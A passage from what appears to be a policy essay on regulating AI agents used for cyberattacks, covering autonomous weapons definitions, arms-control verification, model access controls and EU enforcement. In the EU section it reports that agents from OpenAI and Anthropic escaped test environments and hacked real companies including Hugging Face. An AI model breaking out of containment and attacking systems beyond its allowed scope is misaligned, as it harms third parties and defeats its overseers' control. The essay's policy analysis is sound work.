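- A third gives a team of agents a goal and walks away.

The first two volunteers take a direct part in hostilities because they cause the harm "in one causal step", which is the test in the ICRC's guidance. The third does not meet this test, because the agents make several decisions of their own before any harm occurs. The guidance has another test for people who contribute to a joint operation, but it assumes that the other contributors are human. The third volunteer is therefore in the same category as a worker in an arms factory, whom the enemy may not target personally.

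Under the guidance, people who lay mines and then leave still count as taking a direct part in hostilities. Saito and colleagues reply that a person who lays a mine has already made the decisions that matter, whereas a volunteer who gives AI agents a goal leaves those decisions to the agents. This is convincing if the goal is very broad, but much less so if the volunteer named the target and left only the method to the agents. The argument is only about whom an enemy may attack, so the courts of the target's country could still convict the volunteer of hacking.

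Companies also complicate regulation. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) describe how the user, the maker of the agent software and the developer of the model all contribute to what an attacking agent does. They also point out that requiring human approval protects against accidents but not malicious users, who will approve the attack.

### Do the rules on autonomous weapons cover software?

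The main US policy on weapons that choose their own targets, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, excludes cyber capabilities. Its definition, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2025), covers systems that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", which would otherwise cover many AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. The exemption dates from the original 2012 directive, and the 2023 revision kept it. Vignard cites people familiar with the drafting, who said cyber was exempted because working out rules for it would have delayed a policy that the Pentagon urgently needed for robots.

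Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, an armed drone that picks its own targets generally needs approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before use, but a cyber agent that chooses which networks to target does not. Cyber Command's promise never to release a tool without human control is its own policy, not a requirement of the directive.

International talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems take place in Geneva under a convention on conventional weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, a group of governmental experts met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted a set of draft elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. On 21 November, governments agreed to start developing rules from those elements. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts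 have two years to write the text. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But after opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel, governments left open whether the rules will be legally binding, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

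The draft definition is in paragraph 25, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) analyses. The system must combine at least one weapon with other technology. It must also be capable of finding, choosing and attacking a target, with loss of life, while no human operator intervenes. The paragraph does not settle whether code can be a "weapon", so the following is only a likely reading:

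| System | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that picks targets for an armed drone | Yes | The drone is a weapon and the software works with it |
| A separate agent that finds targets for a missile battery | Probably | The parts only have to operate together |
| An agent that can switch off hospital ventilators | Disputed | People could die, but the system may contain no weapon |
| An agent that can only steal or delete business files | Almost certainly not | It cannot kill |

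The third case matters most for cyber conflict. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair said before the report's adoption that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. If malicious code counts as a weapon, the rules could therefore cover an agent that was sent to spy but could also kill.

But negotiators probably do not intend this. The convention deals with conventional weapons, and Vignard found that the talks on autonomous weapons and on cyber operations involved different diplomats and almost none of the same experts. Türkiye put on record that it accepts the definition only as a description and that the text creates no new obligations. The ICRC (2026) has urged governments not to weaken or narrow the definition, so any explicit reference to software would face a dispute over the definition's scope.

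Even if the rules leave out cyber agents, some of them would suit these agents. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system can make by itself. A system could not significantly change its own mission without human involvement, and its users would need a way to switch it off in time. A state could apply all of these limits and requirements to its own cyber agents without a treaty.

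The ICRC points out that some of the most effective bans, such as those on certain exploding bullets in 1868 and later on blinding lasers, came before armies used the weapons widely. It is probably too late to do the same for AI agents that carry out cyberattacks.

### Why cyber arms control has made little headway

Governments have already tried to control hacking tools the way they control weapons sales. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to their list. According to Happe and colleagues, the rules also covered ordinary security work, such as sending details of a flaw to a foreign colleague or paying a researcher abroad for reporting one. After researchers and large software companies protested, they write, the United States declined to apply the rules as written, and the members narrowed them.

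Limits on nuclear weapons were easier to check because missiles are large, few and hard to hide. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. The two sides regularly exchanged data, could each make up to 18 inspections a year, and agreed not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites. Even so, verification depended on politics. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

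A state could keep all its exploits on one hard drive, but destroying that drive in front of inspectors would not prove that no copies existed elsewhere. An inspector who read an exploit could have the flaw it uses patched. A state that showed a rival which networks its AI agent had entered would lose its access to them.

A treaty also needs a way to establish who broke it. OpenAI and Hugging Face took a week to discover that they were investigating the same intruder, even though neither had reason to hide anything. A state accused of an attack may blame a criminal group, and its accuser may be unable to prove that the state and the group are linked without revealing its own spying. Even if the accuser later proves its case, the state may already have gained what it wanted from the attack.

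### Could inspectors check chips or models instead?

Computing power, like missiles, is easier to monitor than exploits are. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and training a leading model takes buildings full of them, which need so much electricity and cooling that they are hard to hide. Monitoring access to models may also be possible, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can see what customers ask for.

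| What to check | Can anyone count it? | Does checking ruin it? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | Yes, from satellites and on site | No | Warheads in storage |
| Exploits and agents | No | Often, since a rival can patch the flaw | Copies |
| Large groups of AI chips | Mostly | No, but it may expose trade secrets | Models that already exist |
| Use of a company's models | The company can | No | Open-weight models and states' own |

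Counting chips could help enforce a limit on training new models, but it would do little to limit attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through the Zero Energy network cost $168. If a data centre spent $1 billion a year on computing and secretly diverted 0.1% of it, that $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 such runs. An inspector measuring the building's total power use would not notice a difference that small.

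Customer identity checks work better against criminals than against militaries. The HACCA researchers want cloud companies to make these checks stricter, but a military with its own chips and models would not have to pass them.

### Restricting access to models

Developers and governments have tried to control who can use the most capable models. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

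On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) explains that the directive required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. In effect, this disabled the models for every customer. The government let Anthropic restore them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) adds that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and calls the result a licensing system in practice.

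The Trump administration was still withholding details of its AI testing framework in early November, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell what a developer has to show before release, or whether the government blocks models because they are dangerous or for some other reason.

The June action showed that a government can switch off a commercial model within days, which no arms treaty has achieved for an exploit. But it also took the models away from customers using them for defence. Csernatoni and Pawlak, who write about European policy, say the episode shows that one government can abruptly change who has access to such models. They want the European Union to depend less on American models.

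Open-weight releases limit what access controls can achieve. Even if the American government had kept Mythos 5 off the market permanently, anyone could have downloaded the similarly capable Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Access controls therefore only help by giving defenders about half a year to make repairs, unless the countries that publish open models agree to restrict those models too.

### Private companies that attack

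While the US government was restricting AI models, it was also allowing more organisations to carry out cyberattacks. The presidential memorandum of August 2026 created a programme that lets approved companies spy on and disrupt foreign cybercrime groups under federal control. Just Security explains that companies may target a group if it commits cybercrime against the United States, its people or its interests, unless the group is part of a foreign government or works wholly under the direction of one. Unless intelligence agencies provide clear evidence of a link to a government, the companies may target the group.

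This presumption is risky because such links are hard to prove. Suppose that 10 of 100 groups secretly work with a state, and the agencies can prove it for six. Companies could then attack the other four, and the state behind them would see this as an American attack on its own operations. The United States would probably be held responsible, since the companies act under its direction.

The memorandum prohibits operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law, but it does not exclude AI agents. Just Security thinks the administration will probably allow them, and recommends eight safeguards if it does. These include tests on realistic cyber ranges, certification by senior officials with notice to Congress, a way to shut the agents down, a shorter list of permitted targets and stronger penalties for negligent companies.

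There are good reasons to involve companies in the programme. Supporters can argue that many cybercriminals live in countries that will not arrest them, and that the government has too few skilled operators to pursue them all. Neither reason requires a presumption in favour of attack, so the government could let companies act only against groups that its intelligence agencies have explicitly cleared as targets. The memorandum left much of the detail to later guidance, which could still add this restriction.

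### European enforcement and the research exemption

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules with penalties, but it does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

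Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month (Reuters, December 2026). Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the law does not cover these tests. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test met this description once the agents reached real companies. OpenAI and Anthropic could answer that the phrase refers to deliberate trials, and that nobody planned for the agents to leave the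 simulation.

The Commission would have a stronger case for any model already on sale when its developer tested it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face used an unreleased model, but some used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. If the lawyers are right, the Act covers models when customers use them with safeguards, but not when developers test unreleased ones with the safeguards switched off. The worst intrusion of 2026 happened under those conditions. A ruling for the companies would therefore be a good reason to amend the exemption, even if the ruling were legally correct.

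### Narrower promises between rivals

Writing in Just Security, the HACCA researchers see little chance of a complete ban on highly autonomous cyber agents, because states want them too much. They recommend narrower rules, such as a promise not to use such agents against nuclear command, control and communications. One objection is that nobody could verify the promise, and a state might break it by mistake, since the same satellite can carry nuclear and ordinary messages.

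Even without verification, each side has a strong interest in keeping such a promise, because neither gains from making a nuclear-armed rival fear a first strike. The American and Chinese presidents set a precedent in November 2024 when they jointly stated, with no provision for inspections, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. To reduce mistakes, a state could give its agents a list of permitted networks rather than forbidden ones, so that they would have to leave any unfamiliar military network alone.

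The same researchers also want a president, minister or other senior official to approve high-risk operations, with a written assessment of what could go wrong. American covert action already works roughly like this, with presidential approval and reports to Congress. But approval for American military cyber operations has become looser. In 2018, after commanders complained that approval took too long, the United States let the president delegate more of these decisions to the Pentagon. The same year, Congress classed secret military cyber operations as traditional military activity, which the rules on covert action do not cover.

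The delay in getting a minister's approval matters much less for a planned attack than for containing an intruder, because a team that has spent weeks preparing can usually wait another day. A more serious weakness of requiring approval is that a minister who approves an agent's goal has not approved what the agent later decides to do. The approval would therefore have to name the targets and expire on a fixed date, as the draft Geneva rules would require for other weapons.

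Hotlines could help once something has gone wrong. Since 2024 the United Nations has run a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents, which more than a hundred states have joined. However, a rival may not answer, or may not believe what it hears. A government may also deny an attack in good faith, as OpenAI would have done on 17 July. A hotline would be more useful if it carried evidence as well as assurances. For instance, two states could exchange short codes computed from stolen passwords. A match would show that they were looking at the same intruder, without either state revealing the passwords.

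That works only if somebody has noticed the intruder. The HACCA researchers want developers to report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, using common categories and protected channels. Events in 2026 support this proposal. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's announcement, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach about three months late. Companies may worry that reports will invite lawsuits or show attackers what to copy, and some might search less carefully for incidents they would have to disclose. Confidential reporting and some legal protection for prompt disclosure would reduce both problems, but intelligence agencies are unlikely to report their own accidents under any such scheme.

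The most ambitious of these proposals is a pause in developing more capable models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026) reports that Public Citizen and other nonprofits have asked a court in San Francisco to block further work on the most advanced models. A court order would bind only companies in its jurisdiction. If only American developers stopped, open Chinese models would catch up within about half a year, judging by the present gap. A pause would also delay better tools for defenders.

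Supporters of an *agreed* pause can answer that it would bind both sides, and that large training runs are among the few parts of this competition that inspectors could plausibly check. In the assurance game, both sides would keep waiting if inspections made each confident enough of the other's restraint. But existing models would still find flaws, so the benefit would depend on how defenders used the time. Between May and November 2026, maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month from those Anthropic had reported in open-source software, while 4,458 remained unpatched. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years, even if nobody reported another flaw. A six-month pause without more money and people for repairs would leave most of those flaws open.
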